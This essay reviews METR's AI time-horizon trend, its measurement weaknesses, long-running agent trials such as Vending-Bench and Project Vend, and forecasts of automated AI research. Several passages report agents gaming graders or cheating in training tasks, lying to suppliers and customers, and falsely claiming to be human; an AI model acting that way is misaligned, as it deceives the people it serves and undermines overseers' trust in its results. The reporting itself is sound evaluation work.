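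The testers had a financial incentive to work quickly. By Witkin's own account, anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all testers spent on it, and the fastest received a further bonus at the full rate. On a task that took four hours on average, a tester who earned $80 an hour would get $160 for finishing and another $320 for being the fastest, compared with $80 for working an extra hour. That is a strong incentive, but only a weak one for testers who don't expect to win. METR says its testers are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It accepts that their times are probably longer than an expert's would be, because they start each task without the background that an employee has.

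If the testers were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how far this holds by recalculating the horizons with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

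The same analysis found an error that understates the models' horizons, the opposite of what worries Witkin. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the estimated task lengths increased and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler has also asked METR for data to check whether it gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does.

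Witkin's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust any exact figure for a model's horizon. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because an increase from four minutes to several hours is far larger than any plausible error in the human times.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even perfectly measured human times would be of little use if they didn't track what is hard for an AI model. Copying out a long document, for example, takes a person hours but a program almost no time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), a statistical study, checks this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' own results and comparing it with the human time. Examiners grade questions in a similar way, by who gets them right. A task that only the strongest models solve counts as difficult, however quickly people do it.

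On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a human predicts its difficulty well overall. But the curve relating the two changes shape, so doubling the human time doesn't necessarily add the same amount of difficulty at every task length. The study concludes that jumps in the horizon between about 2 and 30 minutes should be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere.

Much of the progress of 2023 and 2024 was in this region. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, had one of about 40. That tenfold increase may represent a larger or smaller gain in ability than a tenfold increase at other lengths. The trend lines since 2023 and since 2024 both start with models in this region, so they may combine doublings that represent different gains in ability. The newest models have horizons well past it, at lengths where METR has few tasks for checking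 how human time relates to difficulty.

### Cheating and known answers

An agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a program checks whether the agent's code runs fast enough, the agent might alter the clock. Since the horizon depends on automatic scores, a model that cheats often could appear able to finish much longer tasks than it can.

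METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious attempts before anyone changes a score. This prevents the crudest errors, but it can't show whether an agent that cheated could have solved the task honestly. If METR counts every such attempt as a failure, it may underestimate the model, and if it counts them as successes, it will overestimate it. The choice is likely to matter most for long tasks, because there are few of them and each one has a large effect on the estimate.

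A model may also have seen the answer in training. According to Witkin, about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, as METR acknowledges. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks in the original set. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. METR keeps its other tasks private, and it tests openly available models only through providers that don't store the data. Memorised answers would raise a model's horizon. They could also make the trend too steep, since newer models have had more time to learn them, though neither METR nor Witkin has measured the size of this effect.

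### Tidy tasks

METR's researchers wrote when they introduced the method that their tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to save money or another limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the task, and its surroundings change little while it works. A project manager in a company has to deal with all of these difficulties. The researchers scored each task of a minute or more on 16 such "messiness factors" and found that the models did worse on the messier tasks. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result, because the messier tasks are more realistic.

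Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% is out of date, but the gap remains relevant. In later work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks parts of it. It also found that horizons in other fields vary widely but have grown exponentially at similar rates. If horizons on messy work start lower but follow the same trend, the only effect of using tidy tasks would be that the chart shows each horizon too early. A horizon ten times shorter would lag by a little over three doublings, which is about a year at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

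However, most of the fields in METR's comparison have tests with definite answers, so it can't show whether models are improving as quickly at messy work. Figures from inside AI companies suggest that they lag considerably there. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing.

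## Long work that has no fixed answer

A program can't grade a product manager's six-month effort to win back lost customers as a pass or a fail. She has to decide which customers are worth winning back, give up ideas that aren't working, and remember months later why she ruled one out. Most work on the scale of an organisation is more like hers than like METR's software tasks, and AI companies and research groups have now tried agents on some of it.

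### Coherence and judgement

Coherence means keeping to a goal and a consistent picture of the situation over a long project. The product manager loses coherence if she offers a discount in May that she abolished in April. Judgement means deciding what is worth doing, and whether a result is good enough, when no agreed rule settles the question. She shows poor judgement if she wins back thousands of customers who each cost more to serve than they pay.

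A checkable task needs little judgement, because whoever wrote the checking program has already decided what counts as success. METR's researchers acknowledged this about their own tasks, writing in a passage Witkin quotes that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Long checkable tasks, such as METR's debugging tasks, do need some coherence. But the goal stays the same and little else changes while the agent works, so the result can't show whether the agent would notice, months later, that its original reason for doing something no longer holds.

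In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo gave several reasons to expect coherence to be difficult. People still struggle with it, although evolution presumably favoured it strongly. As a model works on a long task, its situation differs more and more from its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and calendar time, so it produces less data. An agent that practises running a shop for a month at a time gets twelve results a year, compared with more than 50,000 for one that practises on ten-minute exercises. A commenter under Ngo's post expected developers to avoid most of this extra computation and time by training mainly on shorter tasks and then a little on longer ones.

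### Tests that people have to mark

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement about AI research. According to Newsroom America, in one task models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored those evaluations. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

The reported results for evaluation design seem to conflict. METR's staff considered none of the AI-written designs useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence. A design might be sound enough to discuss at a meeting but not worth the weeks it would take to build. If so, the models have improved but have not yet produced an evaluation that METR would use.

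METR's researchers are well placed to say which evaluations they would use, but that is a narrow test of general judgement. The philosophy task has a different weakness, which is that philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. A test can therefore only compare a model's scores with some human standard, and a model with unusual but defensible taste would do badly. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

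METR has also tried a task with a clear score but no known way to improve it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 documented steps. Timing a run checks the result, but somebody has to choose which ideas to try. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

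METR then gave six models the same task, starting from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 for each run. The same sum would pay for enough human work to produce about four gains of 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon", and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The agents were therefore worth paying for small improvements, but people did better with a larger budget. METR considers its figure for the cost of human work very uncertain, and developers have released stronger models since.

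Training on automatic rewards may even make judgement worse in some respects. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. He relies on his own impressions and those of users he quotes rather than on measurements.

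### What researchers at OpenAI and Google hand over

AI companies can also count how often agents complete tasks assigned by company staff. OpenAI published such figures in September 2026, covering January to July, and extended them to October in a November update with a revised method. OpenAI reports that success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

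The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's estimates by task length. The other two apply METR's formula to those estimates, assuming that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
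| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon hardly grew, but it is less reliable because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. His OpenAI figure matches the table partly by luck, because he first raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and broken tools. He compares these horizons with estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability in which a gain of about five points has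 corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Those estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his own figures. He concludes that the benchmark trend badly misrepresents real work and that the gap is growing.

Naam's comparison depends heavily on the share of requests that no agent could fulfil. If 15% are impossible because the researcher described the job badly or a tool failed, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, that cuts the horizon from 27 minutes to less than three. If only 10% were impossible, the horizon would fall to about eight minutes. Naam says his conclusions hold despite the uncertainty in his adjustment, but a small error in it could change the 16-minute figure severalfold. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible requests,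 and it shows faster progress.

The two sets of task lengths are also based on different people. METR times professionals who are new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's lengths describe its own researchers, a job it counts as two hours might take METR's testers up to 20 hours. A tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about threefold and fourfold. Naam knows of this difference and regards the remaining gap as large. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, however, agents would close a fourfold gap in about seven months. OpenAI's lengths are also estimates, and people often underestimate how long their work will take.

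Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent. As they come to trust it, they may give it harder ones, so its success rate will rise more slowly than its ability. They may also withhold tasks they expect it to fail, which makes the rate look too high. The benchmark also has a selection problem. According to a METR note on the limits of time horizons (2026), developers mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Progress on such tasks may well be faster than on work in general.

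OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap exists even if 33 is a poor estimate of its size. A company deciding whether to use an agent should give more weight to the internal figures, because the agent would be replacing the time of staff who already know the company's work. An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still be very useful to these staff. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

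### Running a shop

Running a shop tests whether an agent can act coherently over months, and the bank balance can be used to score the agent without prescribing what it should do. In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each decision is simple, but a full run can use more than 20 million tokens, so the agent has to keep notes.

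Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude assumed that an order had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these failures and when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

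A second version lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries and suppliers who overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro led at its release in November 2025 with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Stronger models have come out since, so $8,000 doesn't show the most that models can earn. Opus 4.6 earned its money partly through dishonesty. It promised customers refunds that it never sent and lied to suppliers about its dealings with their rivals. This can increase the bank balance in the simulation, but the owner of a real business could lose customers or end up in court.

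In a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop. For about a month in spring 2025, an agent named Claudius, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sold snacks and drinks from a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It could search for suppliers and talk to customers over the messaging service Slack. Claudius found specialist products when staff asked for them, but it lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had invented. It gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days. For a time, it also claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods.

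In the next phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had software for tracking customers, stock and costs. The developers also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering requests. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped making weekly losses. Much of the improvement came from procedures that a human shop would also use, so the results don't show that the models alone had become better managers.

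The remaining errors were mostly errors of judgement. Claudius was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery until someone pointed out that American law bans onion futures. It also offered a customer a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A second agent, which served as chief executive, approved most requests for lenient treatment. Anthropic said this was because its training makes the models eager to help, so they tend to treat a customer as a friend to please. A small shop is also an easy case. Anthropic covered the losses, and its own office staff provided plenty of customers, though many of them were trying to trick the agent.

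### Work for clients and research papers

Paid freelance work covers more kinds of job than running a shop. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. People compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at first, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%), and Claude Opus 4.5 later succeeded on nine (3.75%). Common failures included damaged files, missing parts and videos far shorter than the client had requested.

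METR's curve for Opus 4.5 would give it about a 38% chance on an 11.5-hour software task. Poor vision, rather than a lack of coherence or judgement, could explain most of the difference, because many of the projects involve images, video or three-dimensional models. METR's note on time horizons reports that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer by looking at the screen. With a horizon that much shorter, the same curve gives a 4% to 7% chance. The low scores also come from models a year older than the ones behind OpenAI's latest figures.

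Pay is no better a guide to what agents can do. The same METR note mentions SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of freelance software jobs with their real prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) separates engineering from judgement in research. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. But the pattern agrees with METR's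 evaluation designs, where models could produce competent work that the experts didn't want.

### Learning on the job

Steven Byrnes based a more fundamental objection on his month of designing a new lidar. In comments under Ngo's post, he argued that the important part of the work was what he learned during it. He asked readers to imagine someone who spends weeks taking apart a very strange machine, unlike anything on the internet, and swapping its pieces. Afterwards, that person can answer new questions about it in a second. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns about the machine has to fit in its context, the text it can read. Byrnes thought that knowledge in the weights can do things that knowledge in the context can't, and observed that no amount of text in its context would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3.

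Ngo thought it unfair to test a model on one expert's unpublished project, since GPT-4 probably knew many things about lidar that the expert didn't. Byrnes replied that choosing a promising area and exploring it is an important human ability. He said that if GPT-4 couldn't answer an expert's question in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years. He wrote that a system that became steadily more capable in any field by running for longer would be quite unlike the language models of 2023. Reasoning models have since weakened this part of his argument, because they solve harder problems when they run for longer. But the small gains in the NanoGPT test show that they don't improve without limit.

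An agent could make up for fixed weights by keeping notes. Claudius did better with proper records, and GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that managed its context. But notes help only if the agent writes down the right things and later reads them correctly. The early Vending-Bench agents had notes and still lost track of their deliveries. Byrnes's grasp of his lidar would be hard to write down in full, since he could answer questions he had never considered. An agent might instead work out each answer from its notes, which would be slower than recall but perhaps faster than a person.

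A longer context would let the agent keep the whole record instead of a summary. Leading models of early 2026 could take in about a million tokens at once, while a single run of the first Vending-Bench could use more than 20 million. The agent would still have to keep most of a month's work in notes unless its context grew much longer or the work produced much less text. Backlund and Petersson also saw agents break down before the context was full, which suggests that more space wouldn't prevent every failure.

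Developers could also train the model further on what it did during the month, which would answer Byrnes most directly because it changes the weights. In 2025, researchers at MIT tested a method called SEAL, in which a small language model writes its own training material from a new text. After training on this material, the model answered 47% of questions about the text without seeing it again, up from about a third. But as it learned one text after another, it did worse on the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Learning facts from a passage is also much easier than forming new concepts about an unfamiliar device. A company would also need its own version of the model, and might not want to share its designs with the developer.

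Byrnes also predicted that language models would never manage unusual programming tasks that take a person a few weeks to figure out. If the reported horizons of about a work week are roughly right, agents are getting close to tasks of that length, at least where a program can check the result. Those tasks may require less learning than his lidar did. A fairer test would give an agent a month with a device that is absent from its training data, then ask it questions its notes don't answer.

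## Whether the trend extends to work the size of a project

Designing an airliner or building a company takes a team years, far longer than any task METR has timed. People who expect neural networks to manage such work soon mostly argue by extrapolation. They say that the time horizon has grown at a steady rate, that whatever made it grow will continue, and that no barrier separates tasks of hours from tasks of years. The dates projected from the trend are unreliable unless all three claims are roughly true.

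### The dates the trend implies

In May 2026, METR added the last figure to its chart on the old tasks, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A person-month is about 167 hours, a little over ten times as long, or 3.4 doublings. The table extends this calculation to larger amounts of work, starting from May 2026. It uses two doubling times, the 3.6 months that The Information reported in November and METR's original estimate of seven months.

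| Amount of work | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person-month | 167 | 3.4 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One person-year | 2,000 | 7.0 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
| A hundred person-years | 200,000 | 13.6 | June 2030 | April 2034 |

If the projection starts instead from the reported work week of 40 hours in November 2026, these dates move by about three months at most. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves them more. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and if that ratio holds, reaching 80% success takes another 3.4 doublings. Agents could then complete four out of five person-year jobs in mid-2029 on the faster trend and in mid-2032 on the slower one.

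### Why a hundred person-years is a different kind of figure

The last row of the table treats a hundred person-years as one very long task, though work of that size is almost never a single task. Fifty engineers might do it in two years, each doing a series of jobs that take days or weeks. METR's horizon measures only work that people can't easily split, so the trend doesn't directly apply to a project that nobody would attempt alone.

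Ajeya Cotra argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. A simple browser game takes a day to write, and its separate parts constantly affect each other. A month-long project can benefit from a design document and several workers, and teams nearly always break several person-years of work into milestones. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Eighty hours is only one doubling beyond the reported horizon of a work week, but that horizon is measured at 50% success, which is far from reliable.

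Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project and not only their own part. She guesses that it might take two months to divide a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed to understand the whole. Planning would then be the longest single task in the project, at about 330 hours, or 4.4 doublings from 16 hours. Some work may not be divisible even then, as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests.

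One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, the fifty engineers' project counts as two years, or 4,000 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours takes eight doublings instead of 13.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, the projected date would move from mid-2030 to autumn 2028. But a team can't do a short task much faster than one person can, so the two measures have been nearly the same for METR's tasks so far, and nobody has a separate trend in team time to extend.

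### How steady the trend is

The trend is hardest to interpret for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty hardly increases across this range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that starts in this range probably overstates how fast ability was growing.

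Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty, as an extrapolation requires. But the study's data include few tasks of eight hours or more, so they provide little evidence about tasks that take weeks and none about tasks that take years.

The 80% horizon may also have grown less steadily than the 50% horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post published after METR's January revision, saw little progress in the 80% chart after GPT-4, then a rapid rise as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier, slower rate after o3 in April 2025. Someone replied that the 50% chart showed no such clear slowdown and that a few more models would help to settle the question. If the commenter is right, the usual 50% chart is too optimistic for employers who need reliable work.

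Small changes in pace make a large difference over many doublings. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a person-year in about 19 months instead of 25, and becomes infinite after 36. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches a person-year in about 34 months. These cases would be hard to tell apart in METR's data yet, since the second doubling would take 3.2 months if the pace were quickening and 4.0 if it were slowing.

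### Whether long tasks need long training

An agent might have to practise year-long projects before it could do them, or it might learn skills on short exercises and apply them to longer work. In a 2020 forecasting report, Cotra analysed this question using the "horizon length", which is the amount of experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a change to its weights was an improvement. This may be about a word when the task is predicting text, but it could be the whole project when the task is managing one.

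Training takes many such trials, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the horizon length. With the same number of trials, a model rewarded only after each 167-hour project would need about 600,000 times as much computation as one rewarded after every second of work. Cotra considered several horizon lengths because she didn't know which would be necessary. Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* cites her report as one reason to expect long tasks to be difficult for neural networks.

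Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was the commenter who expected developers to train mainly on shorter tasks. By his account, Cotra and others thought transformative AI would take a training run of something like 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, ten million times the roughly 10²⁹ he expected to be enough. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training computation has grown three to four times a year, a rate at which it would take 12 to 15 years to grow that much. This assumption alone could therefore move a forecast from the 2020s to the 2040s.

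The two men also disagreed about the pace. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were at the one-second level of his scale. He counted a day as 10,000 seconds and guessed the level would rise tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six to seven years away, around 2029 or 2030. He called the estimate very haphazard. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought systems that had mastered 2,000-second tasks (about half an hour) would need only a little more scaling and tuning to handle much longer ones, and would also speed up AI research. He expected systems to reach the 2,000-second level in 2026 and the 10,000-second level less than a year later.

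Ngo's rate works out to a doubling every 5.4 months, which lies between METR's original estimate and its recent ones. METR found faster growth after 2023, as Kokotajlo expected, but growth has not clearly sped up again since 2024. This looks more like a single increase in the growth rate than continuing acceleration. METR's results can't settle the argument, because Ngo and Kokotajlo were forecasting systems that could do nearly all intellectual tasks of a given length, and METR tests mainly software work.

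The evidence on training so far favours Kokotajlo. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Agents usually work several times faster than people, but they still could not have practised many year-long projects from start to finish in that time, and the horizon rose anyway. However, developers don't publish the lengths of the tasks they train on, which may well include tasks of several hours. Nobody has shown that training on tasks of that length produces the skills that matter most over a year, such as noticing that the original goal no longer makes sense.

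Ngo's argument from human evolution gives only weak guidance. One commenter replied that evolution has had only about 50,000 years to adapt people to complex abstract plans, so people might struggle with coherence because they weren't selected for it rather than because it is hard. Another pointed out that our ancestors already had to plan months ahead when choosing where to live and hunt.

### How Ngo's predictions turned out

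Ngo also predicted that by the end of 2025 neural networks would probably write more effective multi-step plans for the real world than any human, averaged over many fields. For example, across all the businesses that had hired the consulting firm McKinsey, an AI would write better plans than any single person could. This is plausible, since a model can have broad knowledge and no consultant knows every industry. But nobody appears to have run such a comparison, and the planning competitions that models did well in used formal puzzles.

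Ngo thought that in 2025 the best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days", and that prediction came true. The longest time horizon METR measured that year was about five hours, and Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss for part of the year. Kokotajlo replied to Ngo that AI would be able to do nearly everything on his list of remaining human strengths by the end of 2027. The reported horizon of a work week makes Kokotajlo's date look more realistic than it did in 2023, but an agent that fails half of its tasks of that length isn't pursuing its plans robustly.

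Ngo was probably too optimistic about shorter tasks. He expected networks to beat any human by the end of 2025 at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, which would cut Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 320 minutes to between three and eight.

According to Ngo, writing plans down "doesn't get you very far", because the best plans are often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

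### Why growth might slow down or speed up

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computation that developers buy. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, a developer can spend ten times as much on it and increase the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Further growth then depends on buying more chips, which the post argues would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

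A slowdown wouldn't undo the growth in horizons that has already happened. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. If the fast pace continues through 2027, the post projects horizons of about six months in early 2028, which agrees with the table above.

The cost of running agents could also limit progress. Toby Ord argues that much of the recent gain came from letting models use more computation on each task. If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, agents will eventually cost more than the people they replace. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. At that rate, a 16-hour task would cost $2,400 if done by a person paid $150 an hour and about $72 if done by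 an agent. A company could pay for several attempts and keep the best, if it could identify the best one cheaply. For a year-long project with no automatic test, checking the attempts might cost more than producing them.

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was already using $2,400 worth of agent computation a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That would pay for 16 hours of human work at $150 an hour. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Spending can't keep growing by 62% a month for long, so any progress that depends on that growth has to slow too.

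The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI helps to develop AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no sign of anything that would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

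### What a larger budget buys

A project also costs more than a short task, and METR (2026) has measured how agents' results grow with their budget. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agent kept up with people only up to a budget of $3,300. That pays for 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour, while a person-year costs $300,000. The best agent therefore fell behind people at a budget far smaller than a project's.

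METR explains the pattern by comparing optimisation to picking apples. The agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, so it beats a person for the first few dollars and then stalls, while the person keeps picking more slowly. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the harvest, because it has already taken the apples it can reach. On this account, earlier work by agents reduces what the next agent can add, but earlier work by people doesn't put it at any greater disadvantage.

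Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to four groups of expensive chips and used them wastefully. METR thinks that better software would make the same gains much cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the largest gain an agent could reach. The Decoder reports that the models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. It values the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, and even the best agent's contribution looks small by comparison.

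The test covers only one problem and only agents working alone. A person who used an agent for the easy improvements might do better than either alone, although METR's earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. The newer models also did much better than the older ones, and METR expects that agents' returns will eventually stop diminishing faster than people's, so that people never overtake them. If that happened throughout advanced AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

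### Forecasts that disagree

Published forecasts mostly concern AI research, which forecasters care about because it could speed up everything else. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon it would need from three years to one. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach one year around mid-2029, so his date appears to assume some acceleration.

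By August the same forecasters had become somewhat less confident in the measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They began to use how much AI speeds up engineers instead.

Forecast dates moved again after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers this only somewhat less likely than not. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. METR's *Notes* include a slower forecast, from a simple model that Thomas Kwa built in February. The table shows what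 each forecast is about.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, in METR's *Notes* | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Cotra | March 2026 | AI does all AI research and development, with no humans needed | About 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated Coder: a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
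| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

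Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A company could replace its programmers and still need people to choose research directions. It could also automate AI research while its lawyers and sales staff kept their jobs.

The November forecasts depend heavily on METR's study, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single reason they changed their minds. The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The forecasters' different methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several start from the same estimated speed-up, so an error in that estimate would make all of those dates wrong.

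Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Three months before the study, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from the study. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra wrote in March that her January forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". Of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

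Cotra may then have overcorrected. In March she raised her guess for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, a work week, is longer than her first guess and much shorter than her second, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

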